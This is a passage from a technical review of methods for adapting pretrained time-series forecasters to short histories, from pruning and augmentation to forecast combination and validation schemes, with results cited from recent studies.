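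Averaging takes less compute to tune, because each value of $\lambda$ requires a new training run, while one run is enough to try any number of values of $w$. Setting $w = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, so the user can always fall back on it. For LoRA, averaging means multiplying the product $BA$ by $w$, not each matrix, because halving both $A$ and $B$ would leave only a quarter of the update.

Averaging the weights of two models may produce a model that forecasts worse than either, although this is unlikely if fine-tuning moved the weights only a little. Averaging the two models' forecasts is safer because, under squared or quantile loss, the averaged forecast never has a larger loss than the average of the two models' losses. However, the user has to run both models.

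The theory by Hao and colleagues supports both the penalty and the averaging, but their experiments used language models and don't show how strong the penalty should be for a forecaster with 50 observations. The main reason to try these methods on short series is that each has one setting, and it is safe to err in one direction when choosing it.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, remove part of the network before fine-tuning the rest. They found that pretrained forecasters use only some of their parts on any one dataset. In the larger of two Time-MoE models, half of the attention heads changed their input by less than 1%. In Chronos and Time-MoE, 20% to 60% of the feed-forward channels never became active. Fine-tuning can cause these unused parts to fit noise.

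The method attaches a switch $m_i$, initially 1, to every input and output channel of every linear layer. The importance of a channel is the change in loss from setting its switch to 0. Testing each channel separately would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the change from derivatives:

$$s_i \approx \left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2\right|,$$

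where $g_{n,i}$ is the derivative of the loss on window $n$ with respect to $m_i$. After each batch, the program updates a running average of the scores and removes the channels with the lowest. Ordinary fine-tuning of the remaining weights follows.

Pruning a model before fine-tuning it gave a lower error than fine-tuning the whole model in 83% of comparisons, across seven pretrained models and six datasets. The average reduction in mean squared error ranged from 1.0% for TTM to 4.4% for the smaller Time-MoE, and the largest single reduction was 22.8%. Where pruning raised the error, the increase was less than 2%.

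Some of the larger gains from pruning reflect how poorly full fine-tuning performed. On weather data, Chronos-Bolt's error was 0.268 after full fine-tuning and 0.221 with pruning, but LoRA alone reduced it to 0.232. On ETTh1, one of the two datasets with the least training data, all the methods scored between 0.421 and 0.424.

Even that dataset has 8,545 hourly training steps for each of seven variables. On a much shorter series, the importance scores become unreliable. The derivatives $g_{n,i}$ for a channel that contributes nothing useful are positive on some windows and negative on others, and they cancel over thousands of windows. Over 15 overlapping windows they may not cancel, in which case the channel looks important because it fits the noise. Zhao and colleagues warn that scores from the training set can overfit when a series changes a lot over time. They also computed the scores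 in batches of 8,192 windows, while the weekly transformer data yield only about 336 windows in total.

Tuning is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues tried only some of the 288 possible combinations of six pruning rates, six settings for the running average and eight learning rates. ETTh1 and ETTh2 each provided 2,881 validation steps for comparing these settings, but even then validation error was not fully reliable. Zhao and colleagues limited Time-MoE, Moirai and Chronos to one pass over the data, because further passes usually lowered the validation error but raised the test error. A user relying on validation error alone would have trained for too long.

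The pruning scores may not have to come from the target dataset if a related one is available. Zhao and colleagues pruned Chronos-Bolt on data from one of two electrical transformers and tested it on the other. The pruned model forecast better than the original in all eight pairings they tried, with errors 1% to 10% lower. Someone with a short series could therefore prune on a longer series of the same kind and use the short one only for the final training, or not at all.

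### Multi-scale fine-tuning

*Multi-Scale Finetuning* adds parts to the network. It averages each training window over blocks of two, four and sometimes eight steps, and trains the model to forecast the original and averaged versions together. Averaging two values with independent noise halves the noise variance, so slow patterns are clearer at the coarser scales.

The pretrained weights stay frozen. Each scale has its own small layer after the input and its own rank-16 LoRA adapters, and further layers pass information between neighbouring scales. The model then stretches the coarse forecasts to the original resolution and combines the forecasts from all scales using learned weights.

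The gains depend strongly on the sampling frequency. The table gives mean squared errors for the 91-million-parameter Moirai, averaged over horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

| Dataset | Interval | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Multi-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | 0.381 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.332 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 0.246 | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| ETTh1 | 1 hour | 0.412 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.407 |
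| ETTh2 | 1 hour | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.358 | 0.352 |

On the hourly data, the method improved on the zero-shot forecast by about 1%. *Multi-Scale Finetuning* attributes the larger gains on minute-level data to the richer patterns in that data. The hourly datasets also have a quarter as many time steps as ETTm1, so a shortage of data could contribute.

The study also shows that a model can score well on average and still give overconfident ranges. On hourly traffic data from Istanbul, full fine-tuning of the same Moirai model raised the average quantile loss only from 0.116 to 0.120, but raised the interval score for the 95% range from 4.46 to 7.27. Multi-scale fine-tuning lowered the two scores to 0.098 and 3.69. On solar power data, however, the smaller Moirai had its lowest quantile loss with the multi-scale method but a worse interval score than after full fine-tuning or LoRA.

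This is not a lightweight method. The smaller Moirai has 14 million parameters, six layers and vectors of 384 numbers. With three added scales, the layers that connect neighbouring scales contain

$$6 \times 6 \times 384^2 \approx 5.3\text{ million}$$

weights if each is a full matrix, before counting the adapters. The learned combination matters too. Replacing it with a simple average raised the error on ETTm1 from 0.353 to 0.380, which is worse than full fine-tuning at 0.367.

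The shortest dataset in the study has 8,760 hourly values from each of 137 solar plants. With only 50 monthly values, averaging in eight-month blocks leaves about six points and removes the yearly cycle, while four-month blocks leave only three points per year. A series that short supports at most one extra scale, so choosing the number of scales on validation data would hardly be worthwhile.

### Augmentation in SIFT

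Augmentation creates altered copies of the training windows so that the model cannot rely on their exact details. The method in *SIFT*, from September 2026, looks for alterations to which the model is too sensitive. It works as follows:

1. Arrange the context as a trajectory matrix, whose columns are short overlapping stretches of it. With six values and a width of three, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} y_1 & y_2 & y_3 & y_4 \\ y_2 & y_3 & y_4 & y_5 \\ y_3 & y_4 & y_5 & y_6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

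2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of basic shapes and ranks them by how much of the matrix they account for. The first few, the core, usually capture the trend and the main cycles. The last ones are mostly noise. Between them lies a middle group with some structure, which SIFT treats as the likeliest source of patterns that won't recur.
3. Freeze the forecaster and train a small second network to produce disturbances that change its forecasts as much as possible. Keep only the part of each disturbance that lies in the middle group, and penalise the second network for anything in the core.
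4. Fine-tune the forecaster on the real data with an extra loss, the squared difference between its forecasts for the original and the disturbed context.
5. In each batch, pick the windows that fluctuate most and split them into a smooth trend and a remainder. Join the trend of one window to the remainder of another, and train the model to forecast the matching combination of their futures.

*SIFT* reports results for four pretrained models on ten datasets. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over the datasets and four horizons.

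| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Multi-scale | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0.405 | 0.522 | 0.379 | 0.357 |
| UniTS | 0.391 | 0.584 | 0.388 | 0.368 |
| Moirai | 0.415 | 0.624 | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| Sundial | 0.439 | 0.650 | 0.513 | 0.399 |

SIFT reduced the error of full fine-tuning by 6% to 12%. The LoRA results are misleading because some runs appear to have failed. On the Solar dataset, LoRA's error was 1.87 for UniTS and Moirai and 1.92 for Sundial, while full fine-tuning scored about 0.2 with all three. Without Solar, LoRA is 7% to 11% worse than full fine-tuning for these models, instead of about 50% worse. Timer's LoRA results have a similar fault on ETTm1, where the error jumps from 0.37 at a horizon of 192 steps to 1.22 at 336.

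The tables contain no zero-shot errors, so they don't show whether fine-tuning was worth doing. For Moirai, a comparison with the multi-scale study suggests that on some datasets it was not. Moirai's error after fine-tuning with SIFT was 0.489 on ETTh1 and 0.370 on ETTh2. In the multi-scale study, the smaller Moirai had errors of 0.416 and 0.355 on the same datasets and horizons without fine-tuning. That study used contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, while *SIFT* allowed at most 512, so a longer context may have helped more than the augmentation.

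Random disturbances, a much simpler augmentation, gave about half of the benefit of the complete method. Across four datasets, UniTS had an average error of 0.448 after ordinary full fine-tuning, 0.432 with random disturbances and 0.417 with the complete method. Disturbances designed to mislead the model raised the error on two of the four datasets when they were not confined to the middle group.

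The random version is more practical for a short series because the complete method requires at least seven settings, including the width and spacing of the columns, the two boundaries between the groups and the weights of the two extra losses. The six datasets that *SIFT* shares with the multi-scale study have between 17,420 and 69,680 time steps, which is enough to tune them.

Short contexts also make the split too coarse. A context of 36 months gives at most 18 basic shapes. *SIFT* tested cores containing 5%, 8% and 10% of the shapes, which is one or none of these 18. A steady yearly cycle needs two shapes, and the average level needs a third. The disturbances could therefore alter the seasonal pattern and train the model to ignore it. *SIFT* found that accuracy fell sharply when the core was empty.

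### The mean-prediction trap on noisy data

Step 5 rewards the model for reproducing the remainder as well as the trend, which discourages forecasts that are too smooth. This addresses the mean-prediction trap, which *SIFT* attributes to differences between the new data and the pretraining data.

Whether that is desirable depends on the remainder, which is everything left after smoothing. On a noisy series the remainder is mostly noise, for which a flat forecast is correct. Training the model to match it would then encourage the overfitting that step 4 is meant to prevent.

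The way *SIFT* selects windows makes this more likely. It measures fluctuation by total variation, the sum of the absolute changes from one step to the next. A daily cycle in hourly data that swings between −1 and 1 changes by an average of 0.17 per step. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes by an average of 0.23 per step, although its variance is less than a tenth of the cycle's. Ranking windows by this measure can therefore select the noisiest windows rather than those with the strongest patterns.

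SIFT's lower squared errors show that much of the detail it recovered on its ten datasets was real. The datasets are mainly electricity, weather and other physical measurements with strong cycles, so the result may not hold for monthly patient counts or stock returns. For those, a user could keep the disturbances and leave out step 5.

### Pooling related series

Data from similar series can supply what a single history lacks. Suppose that each series needs its own constant correction, and that the true corrections vary between series with variance $\tau^2$. Estimating the correction from the target's own history adds an expected squared error of $v$. Using the average estimate from $m$ other series adds

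$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right) + \frac{v}{m}$$

instead, if the noise is independent between series. With 40 examples per series, $v$ is $0.025\,s^2$, as before. Pooling 20 series gives $0.012\,s^2$ if $\tau^2 = 0.01\,s^2$, but $0.054\,s^2$ if $\tau^2 = 0.05\,s^2$. It halves the error when the series are alike and doubles it when they are not.

Lee, Ponti and Storkey (2026), in *Adapting Time Series Foundation Models through Data Mixtures*, tested MixFT, their method of dividing pooled data into more uniform groups. MixFT runs every training window through the pretrained model, then groups the windows by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting vectors. Windows from one dataset can fall into different groups, for example because some end in a rapid change and others don't. MixFT then trains one rank-2 LoRA adapter per group. For a new series, it finds the most probable group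 and forecasts with that group's adapter.

They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others, so the target's own history served only as context. The table gives the MASE of Chronos-Bolt on seven of the ten.

| Test dataset | Zero-shot | One shared adapter | MixFT, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BizITObs-App | 3.494 | 1.060 | 0.989 |
| CloudD2 | 1.572 | 1.342 | 1.343 |
| US-Births | 1.014 | 0.967 | 0.942 |
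| CloudD1 | 1.511 | 1.553 | 1.485 |
| M4-Monthly | 7.670 | 7.580 | 7.638 |
| M4-Daily | 7.175 | 7.254 | 7.238 |
| ETTm2 | 0.723 | 0.731 | 0.730 |

MixFT was the best method overall, but its median improvement over zero-shot forecasting on the ten datasets was less than 1%. The two largest gains were on BizITObs-App and CloudD2, and the training data included other datasets from both collections. Training on related datasets did not always help, since M4-Hourly and M4-Weekly did not help with M4-Daily. On most datasets, whether the model used one adapter or two mattered less than whether the training data contained anything useful.

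Each of the five rival methods did worse than the zero-shot model by at least 0.01 on three or more datasets. The worst was training a separate adapter on each dataset and averaging the adapters' weights, which raised the error on M4-Monthly from 7.67 to 9.03. Averaging adapters differs from averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with its own pretrained weights, because adapters trained on different data may encode incompatible changes.

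Pooling has a practical advantage over the other methods, because the user can choose settings on the pool without using the short target series. Lee and colleagues chose two groups based on the last 10% of each training dataset, and two also worked best on the test datasets. But their test contexts had 520 steps, so the experiment does not show how well the method assigns a series of 50 values to a group. Pooling also assumes that the target resembles something in the pool, which the user has to judge.

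### Synthetic series and replay

If no related data exist, a user who knows what kind of process produced the series can simulate that process to create training data. Carriero and colleagues did this for macroeconomic data. Won (2026) did it for machines and other physical systems that respond to an input, in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*. Won fully fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which took 26 minutes on one computer.

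The aim was to predict how a system's output would change if its future input changed. Won scores predictions by dividing the size of the error by the size of the true change, so a model that predicts no change scores 1. Fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.17 on simulated oscillators and from 0.61 to 0.30 on a friction system that was not in the training data.

Tests on measured systems used ordinary forecast error as the metric. The test closest to the short-series case used recorded water levels in connected tanks, with 512 steps of context. Fine-tuning reduced the error from 1.20 to 0.43, roughly matching that of the best classical method fitted to the same context. The training used no real data, so the model could not overfit the tank records.

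The simulations may not match the target. On Silverbox, a measured dataset, fine-tuning on simulations raised the error from 0.54 to 0.63, while a classical autoregressive model scored 0.08. Silverbox oscillates about once every nine steps, but the simulated systems had periods of 10 to 60 steps. Simulating a wider range of periods lowered the error to 0.44. Even a small gap in the simulated range can therefore matter, and it is hard to notice from a short real series.

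Training on simulated systems also worsened the model's ordinary forecasts, raising the median MASE on 200 hourly series from the M4 collection from 0.69 to 0.89. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes other series into the training data to preserve the model's existing abilities. When Won added as many weekly M4 series as simulated ones, the median MASE rose further, to 0.97, though most of the gains on the simulated systems remained.

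This was a single run, and the replayed series were weekly while the test series were hourly. Replay did reduce forgetting in Karaouli and colleagues' experiments, but they replayed examples from the same datasets they used to measure forgetting. Lee and colleagues drew half of each training batch from Chronos-Bolt's pretraining data for every fine-tuning method they compared, so their results don't show how much replay helped.

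Replay probably has to include series similar to those on which the model should stay accurate, which is difficult when the developers have not released the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues could not fully identify Moirai's pretraining data, so they replayed Chronos-Bolt's instead. An L2-SP penalty or weight averaging needs only the pretrained weights, but both also limit how much the model can learn from the new data.

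## Adapting a forecaster without training its weights

A user can also change the model's inputs or adjust its forecasts afterwards without changing the pretrained weights, which preserves what the model learned in pretraining. However, most of these methods still estimate something from the target data, and with 50 noisy observations even a small correction can overfit.

### Related series as examples

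In-context adaptation gives the model related series as examples, but most forecasters need preparation before they can use them. In *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models*, Faw, Sen and colleagues (2025) prepared TimesFM in two steps and called the result TimesFM-ICF.

Several rising series joined end to end look like a single series that keeps climbing and dropping. TimesFM-ICF therefore places a separator, a trainable vector, after each example in the input. Every patch can attend to all earlier patches and separators, so the model can detect where one series ends and the next begins.

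The second step was continued pretraining on groups of 50 examples, each up to 640 steps long. Each group came from one long series or from several series in the same dataset. The model had to forecast each example from its earlier values and from the examples before it. This training did not include any of the test datasets.

To forecast patient counts at one hospital, a user gives the model the hospital's recent history, along with examples from its earlier data and from other hospitals. The model's weights do not change. Sen and Zhou note that adding examples slows forecasting, and that choosing the most relevant ones automatically is left to future research.

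On 23 datasets, TimesFM-ICF's error was 6.8% lower than the original TimesFM's, and about the same as when the original was fine-tuned separately on each dataset. An earlier preprint with the same title (Das, Faw and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 18 individual datasets. The table shows mean absolute errors for eight of them.

| Dataset | Original, zero-shot | With examples | Input and output layers trained | Full fine-tuning |
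|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, yearly | 75,955 | 80,365 | 85,916 | 88,211 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 9,536 | 8,202 | 10,726 | 10,140 |
| Tourism, monthly | 3,407 | 2,018 | 2,070 | 2,469 |
| CIF 2016 (forecasting competition) | 438,029 | 647,255 | 1,344,910 | 724,238 |
| Hospital | 17.95 | 17.26 | 18.86 | 19.53 |
| US births | 446 | 400 | 397 | 406 |
| Solar power, weekly | 1,380 | 1,425 | 1,611 | 882 |
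| Australian electricity demand | 426 | 339 | 263 | 178 |

Using examples beat full fine-tuning on 11 of the 18 datasets, but fine-tuning was far better on Australian electricity demand. Forecasting all 18 datasets with examples took about 4 minutes, compared with 115 minutes for training just the input and output layers and 207 for full fine-tuning. The 4 minutes exclude the continued pretraining, which the developers do only once.

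Das and colleagues cite yearly tourism as a small dataset on which in-context examples work better than fine-tuning. Both raised the error compared with the zero-shot model, examples by 6% and fine-tuning by 16%. TimesFM-ICF had a higher error than the original TimesFM on eight of the 18 datasets.

Overfitting of the weights can't explain these losses, because TimesFM-ICF never trained on the target data. Unsuitable examples are one possible cause. On CIF 2016, the error rose from 477,038 with four examples to 647,255 with 50. The continued pretraining may also have made the model worse at some tasks. A version of TimesFM that Das and colleagues trained on longer histories, without examples, did worse than the original on both CIF 2016 and yearly tourism.

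Chronos-2 shares information between series by alternating between attention over time within each series and attention across a group of series at the same point in time. The user chooses which series form a group. Ansari and colleagues suggest that this could be especially helpful when histories are short or differ considerably from the pretraining data. The average benefit on GIFT-Eval is small. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Instance-Adaptive Prompts as Context for Time-Series Foundation Models* that forecasting related variables together lowered Chronos-2's MASE by 1% compared with forecasting them separately.

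None of this helps much with a single series of 50 values, which the model already reads in full.

### Correcting the forecasts

A second approach treats the forecaster as a black box and corrects its output. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORCA, a method of this kind designed for models that users can reach only through an online service. A small linear model predicts the error in the pretrained model's forecast from that forecast and the latest 520 values. As outcomes become known, ORCA stores them and periodically updates the linear model, giving recent cases more weight.

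ORCA then averages the original and corrected forecasts. If $e_0$ and $e_1$ are their recent average errors, the corrected forecast gets the weight

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left((e_1-e_0)/\tau\right)},$$

where $\tau = 0.1$. With $e_0 = 0.4$ and $e_1 = 0.3$, the weight is 0.73. If the correction starts to fail and $e_1$ rises to 0.6, the weight falls to 0.12.

Across five pretrained models and eight datasets, ORCA reduced the mean squared error by an average of 6.3%. In the worst case, the error averaged over three horizons rose by 3.3%. Past errors alone were not enough to make useful corrections, as the average error rose by 0.7% when they were the linear model's only input.

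Less restricted corrections can overfit badly. Dai and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, using the same inputs as ORCA. It reduced error by 2% to 6% on four electrical transformer datasets, but raised it by 114% on exchange rates and 314% on weather data. At a horizon of 96 steps, the regression has 616 inputs for each forecast value, but its first fit used only 512 overlapping windows. The pretrained model was frozen throughout, so the correction alone caused the increases in error.

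ORCA itself is unsuitable for short series because it makes no corrections until it has stored 3,000 past forecasts with known outcomes. With one forecast per time step, that takes over eight years of daily data or 250 years of monthly data. It also corrects only the median, so it can't spread out quantiles that are too close together. A short series has enough data to estimate little more than a single constant correction, shrunk toward zero as in the earlier toy model.

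### Averaging with a classical forecast

The user can instead average the zero-shot forecast with one from another model. Suppose the zero-shot forecast is 108, exponential smoothing gives 94 and the outcome is 100. The average, 101, is closer to the outcome than either forecast. If exponential smoothing had given 104, the average would have been 106, which is better than the zero-shot forecast but worse than exponential smoothing.

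The long-run benefit depends on how often the errors offset each other. Let the two forecasts be unbiased, with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first gets weight $w$, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

If $\sigma_1 = 10$ for the zero-shot forecast, $\sigma_2 = 12$ for the classical one and $\rho = 0.5$, their expected squared errors are 100 and 144, while that of an equal average is 25 + 36 + 30 = 91. The less accurate forecast still helps because its errors partly differ from those of the zero-shot forecast. If the correlation is 0.9, the equal average has an expected squared error of 115, which is worse than the zero-shot forecast's 100.

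The best weight on the zero-shot forecast when $\rho = 0.5$ is 0.68, which lowers the error to 87. But the user has to estimate this weight, and by the earlier formula for the error added by estimating a parameter, doing so from $n$ independent past errors adds about $87/n$. With 12 past errors, the total is 94, worse than the 91 from equal weights. The estimated weight does better only with more than about 22 independent errors. With many related series, a user can estimate one weight from all of them. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that forecasters typically share weights across a dataset in this way.

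Averaging two models' forecasts also protects against picking the worse model. On Jerome and Simon's averaged Hospital series, the best zero-shot model had a MASE of 1.22 and exponential smoothing had 0.83, so an equal average of the two forecasts would have scored at most 1.03. That is worse than exponential smoothing alone, but a user could not have known in advance which model would be more accurate.

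Choosing a classical method to combine with the pretrained forecaster can also lead to overfitting. Jerome and Simon compared four classical methods on their 30 datasets. ARIMA was best on 11, a naive forecast on seven, and exponential smoothing and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on six each. On a noisy series, the method that did best over the last few months may have done so by chance.

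One solution is to fix the combination's members in advance. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025) uses a ready-made combination of four classical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) averages seven models, including exponential smoothing, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, with equal weights chosen before seeing any test results.

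The household study averages the models' forecasts separately at each quantile level. If two normal forecasts have means of 100 and 110 and standard deviations of 10, the averaged forecast has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 10, so the disagreement between the models does not widen it. Averaging the two probability distributions instead would give a standard deviation of 11.2, and this wider forecast may be safer if the models are overconfident.

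There is limited direct evidence for pairing a pretrained forecaster with a classical one on short series. In *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025), combining forecasts improved every pretrained model tested, but the other forecasts came from decision trees and neural networks that also needed training. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) also combines a pretrained model with a small trained forecaster, and continually updates the weight given to each forecast based on recent MASE. With only a few outcomes per year, those weights would mostly reflect noise.

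### Learned prompts and memory modules

Other methods train a small network beside the frozen model. Xiao and colleagues' network produces ten vectors, called prompts, which Chronos-2 processes like extra patches at the start of the context. Part of each prompt is the same for every series, and the rest depends on features of the context, such as its trend, autocorrelation and noise level.

The prompt network has 153,286 trainable parameters, 0.13% as many as Chronos-2. Xiao and colleagues trained it once on the pooled training data from all the GIFT-Eval datasets, so a user can apply it to a new series without further training. The prompt network reduced the MASE, relative to the seasonal naive forecast, from 0.708 to 0.697. LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same pooled data both reached 0.703.

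The prompts also worked better on unfamiliar data. On the TIME benchmark, which shares no datasets with GIFT-Eval, they improved slightly on the zero-shot model. LoRA, full fine-tuning and three other ways of training the model's own weights all made its forecasts worse.

Prompts can still overfit. Xiao and colleagues warn that fixed prompts may fit patterns in the training series that new series do not share. Training the network on a single series of 50 values would mean fitting about 3,000 parameters per value. The features would also vary little between overlapping windows, so the network could learn little about how to adapt the prompts to them.

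*MEMTS* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains two modules. The first, the memory, learns from the target data. For each past window, it learns to predict what followed the most similar other windows, usually three. The second module learns from other datasets how to use these predictions to correct the frozen model's forecast. It includes a gate that scales the correction at each future step.

With the memory, forecasts were about as accurate as they were after training the whole model on the target data. On the PEMS04 traffic dataset, at a horizon of 96 steps, the memory cut the smaller Chronos-Bolt's mean squared error from 2.214 to 0.775, while training the whole model cut it to 0.767. At 720 steps, though, the memory reduced the error only from 0.574 to 0.559.

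Oddly, the zero-shot error was four times as high at the shorter horizon, possibly because the context was short. The study's speed tests pair the 96-step horizon with a 96-step context, which covers only eight hours of this five-minute data. If the accuracy tests used the same pairing, the memory may mainly have supplied a daily cycle that a longer context would have shown.

Freezing the forecaster does not remove the risk of overfitting, because the memory trains on the target data. A short series provides few similar windows, and the method excludes matches that overlap in time to prevent leakage. In the earlier 120-month example, 23 of the 73 windows have no permitted match. The gate reduced errors by 7% to 10% on average, but it was trained on other data to set the memory's weight, so it may give too much weight to a memory trained on a few dozen noisy values.

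### When frozen weights are not enough

For a single short series, the earlier rule favours zero-shot forecasting. A sensible next step is to average the zero-shot forecast equally with a classical one, since equal averaging leaves no combination weights to tune. In-context adaptation is more promising for a retailer with hundreds of short, related sales histories, provided the model can already use examples supplied in its input. Online correction suits frequently measured series because outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers.

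These methods are weaker than fine-tuning when the model makes large systematic errors and there are enough data to correct them. On Australian electricity demand, full fine-tuning had about half the error of in-context adaptation. TimesFM-ICF can use at most 50 examples of 640 steps, or 32,000 values, for each forecast, while fine-tuning can use the entire training set. Prompts and examples also rely on what the frozen network has already learned, so describing the series more fully may not help if the network cannot represent a pattern.

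Correcting a pretrained model's forecasts, or combining them with another forecaster's, can capture patterns the model misses, but only if the correction or the other forecaster can learn those patterns, as ARIMA apparently did on M3-Monthly. Neither approach can supply information that is missing from all the inputs, such as building occupancy in the electricity study.

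## Splitting a time series for validation

Users need validation data to judge whether fine-tuning, or any of its alternatives, will improve future forecasts, because they cannot tell from training error. The validation data usually must come from the same limited history as the training data, and how users divide that history determines what the validation score measures.

### One holdout period or several

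The simplest scheme is a single chronological holdout, in which the model trains on the earlier part of the history and forecasts the part that follows. The score estimates how well a model trained up to one date forecasts the period just after that date.

A single holdout period may be unusual. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a level shift can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the error by 10% in one year and raises it by 5% in each of two others. A holdout covering only the first year would show a 10% reduction in error, although the average change over the three years is zero.

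Rolling-origin validation averages scores over forecasts from several origins, so one odd year matters less. With expanding training data, each model trains on everything before its origin. This suits a user who will eventually train on the whole history, but the earliest models have much less data than the final model will, so their scores tend to understate its accuracy.

With a sliding training window, each model trains only on a fixed length of data before its forecast origin, such as the latest 60 months. This tests a policy of discarding old data, which makes sense if the process keeps changing. If the process is stable, the scores understate how well a model trained on the full history could perform.

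Training the model once and moving only the forecast origin takes less compute than retraining for each origin. Later forecasts have more recent context but use the same weights. This shows how long one tuned model stays accurate, but not how much the result depends on the stretch of history used for training.

### A worked protocol for 120 months

Suppose a user has 120 months of data and needs 12-month forecasts. Each training window has a context of 36 months, as in the earlier example. The user could proceed as follows:

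1. Set aside months 97–120 as the test set.
2. List the recipes to compare. A recipe fixes everything about the procedure, including which weights to train, the learning rate and the number of steps. One recipe should be to leave the model alone.
3. For each recipe, load the pretrained weights, train on months 1–60 and forecast months 61–72. Reload the pretrained weights, train on months 1–72 and forecast months 73–84. Reload them again, train on months 1–84 and forecast months 85–96.
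4. Choose a recipe using the three years of validation scores, and make no further changes to it.
5. Reload the pretrained weights and train on months 1–96 with the chosen recipe.
6. Forecast months 97–108 from month 96, and months 109–120 from month 108, without retraining in between. Calculate the error once, together with the zero-shot error for the same months.

Reloading the weights keeps the comparison consistent, since the third model would otherwise carry over the training of the first two. If a disappointing test result leads the user to try another recipe, months 97–120 become validation data and no longer give an unbiased score. After the test, the user can retrain on all 120 months to forecast the coming year, but the test score then measures the recipe rather than the retrained model.

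The amount of training data grows quickly from one model to the next:

| Model | Training months | Training windows | Months forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validation | 1–60 | 13 | 61–72 |
| Second validation | 1–72 | 25 | 73–84 |
| Third validation | 1–84 | 37 | 85–96 |
| Final | 1–96 | 49 | 97–108 and 109–120 |

A run of 100 steps with eight windows per step uses each window about 62 times in the first validation model but only 16 times in the final one. The recipe may therefore overfit less in the final model than in the first validation year. Fixing the number of passes over the data instead of the number of steps keeps the repetition constant, but the first model then takes fewer steps.

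A single split would train each recipe once, on months 1–84, and validate it on months 85–96. With four fine-tuning recipes, that takes five runs (four for validation and one final run), compared with thirteen for the rolling protocol (twelve and one). At the speed of Won's full fine-tuning of Chronos-2, five runs of 1,000 steps take about an hour and thirteen take just under three hours. The rolling protocol validates on three years instead of one, which reduces the standard error of the average score by about 40% if the years are independent. For a short series, this is usually worth the extra time.

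### Validation with later training data

Rolling origins leave the first 60 months out of validation, while cross-validation uses the data more fully. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation divides the examples at random into K groups and holds out each group in turn while a model trains on the rest. Blocked cross-validation holds out contiguous stretches instead, such as each calendar year. Both methods estimate how well a recipe predicts a missing part of the same process, and they let the model train on data from after the period it has to predict.

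Validating a model on a period earlier than some of its training data gives misleading results if the process changes. If demand jumps in year five and stays high, a model trained on years six to eight has already been fitted to data at the new level when it forecasts year five, which a real forecaster in year four would not have.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that ordinary K-fold can still be valid if the series is stationary, with the same mean, variance and autocorrelations throughout, and the model is purely autoregressive, predicting the series only from its own past values. The model's errors must also be uncorrelated, which typically requires a model flexible enough to capture all the dependence in the series.

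Caceres and Hyndman provide software in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* that uses a Ljung–Box test to check the errors for autocorrelation. If the test finds any, the cross-validation error may be too low, and they advise against using it. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the errors are uncorrelated when the series is short, because the test can then detect only strong correlations.

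The result by Bergmeir and colleagues requires uncorrelated errors, but with a 12-month horizon, forecasts made in neighbouring months have correlated errors even if the model is perfect. The result therefore offers little support for randomly splitting the overlapping windows used to fine-tune a pretrained forecaster.

Uncorrelated errors may not be enough either, according to Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*. Write each outcome as $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the best possible forecast and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat\mu_{-i}$ be the forecast from a model trained without outcome $i$. The expected cross-validation score over $n$ outcomes is

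$$\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\mu_i-\hat\mu_{-i})^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\hat\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i).$$

The first two terms are the unavoidable noise and the model's own error. The third is zero for independent data, but not usually for a time series. Although $y_i$ is missing from the training outcomes, it is still an input for predicting $y_{i+1}$, so its noise affects the trained model. The resulting bias can differ between models and so change which one scores best. The bias disappears as the series gets longer. Lusompa does not measure its size, but suggests blocked methods for users concerned about it.

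*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) is the largest practical comparison of validation methods. It used the first 70% of each of 62 real series to estimate a model's error in eleven ways, then measured the model's actual error on the remaining 30%. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdouts at ten random origins. On the 31 non-stationary series, ordinary cross-validation was among the worst methods, and the single and repeated holdouts were the best. Across all series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error and the chronological methods tended to overestimate it.

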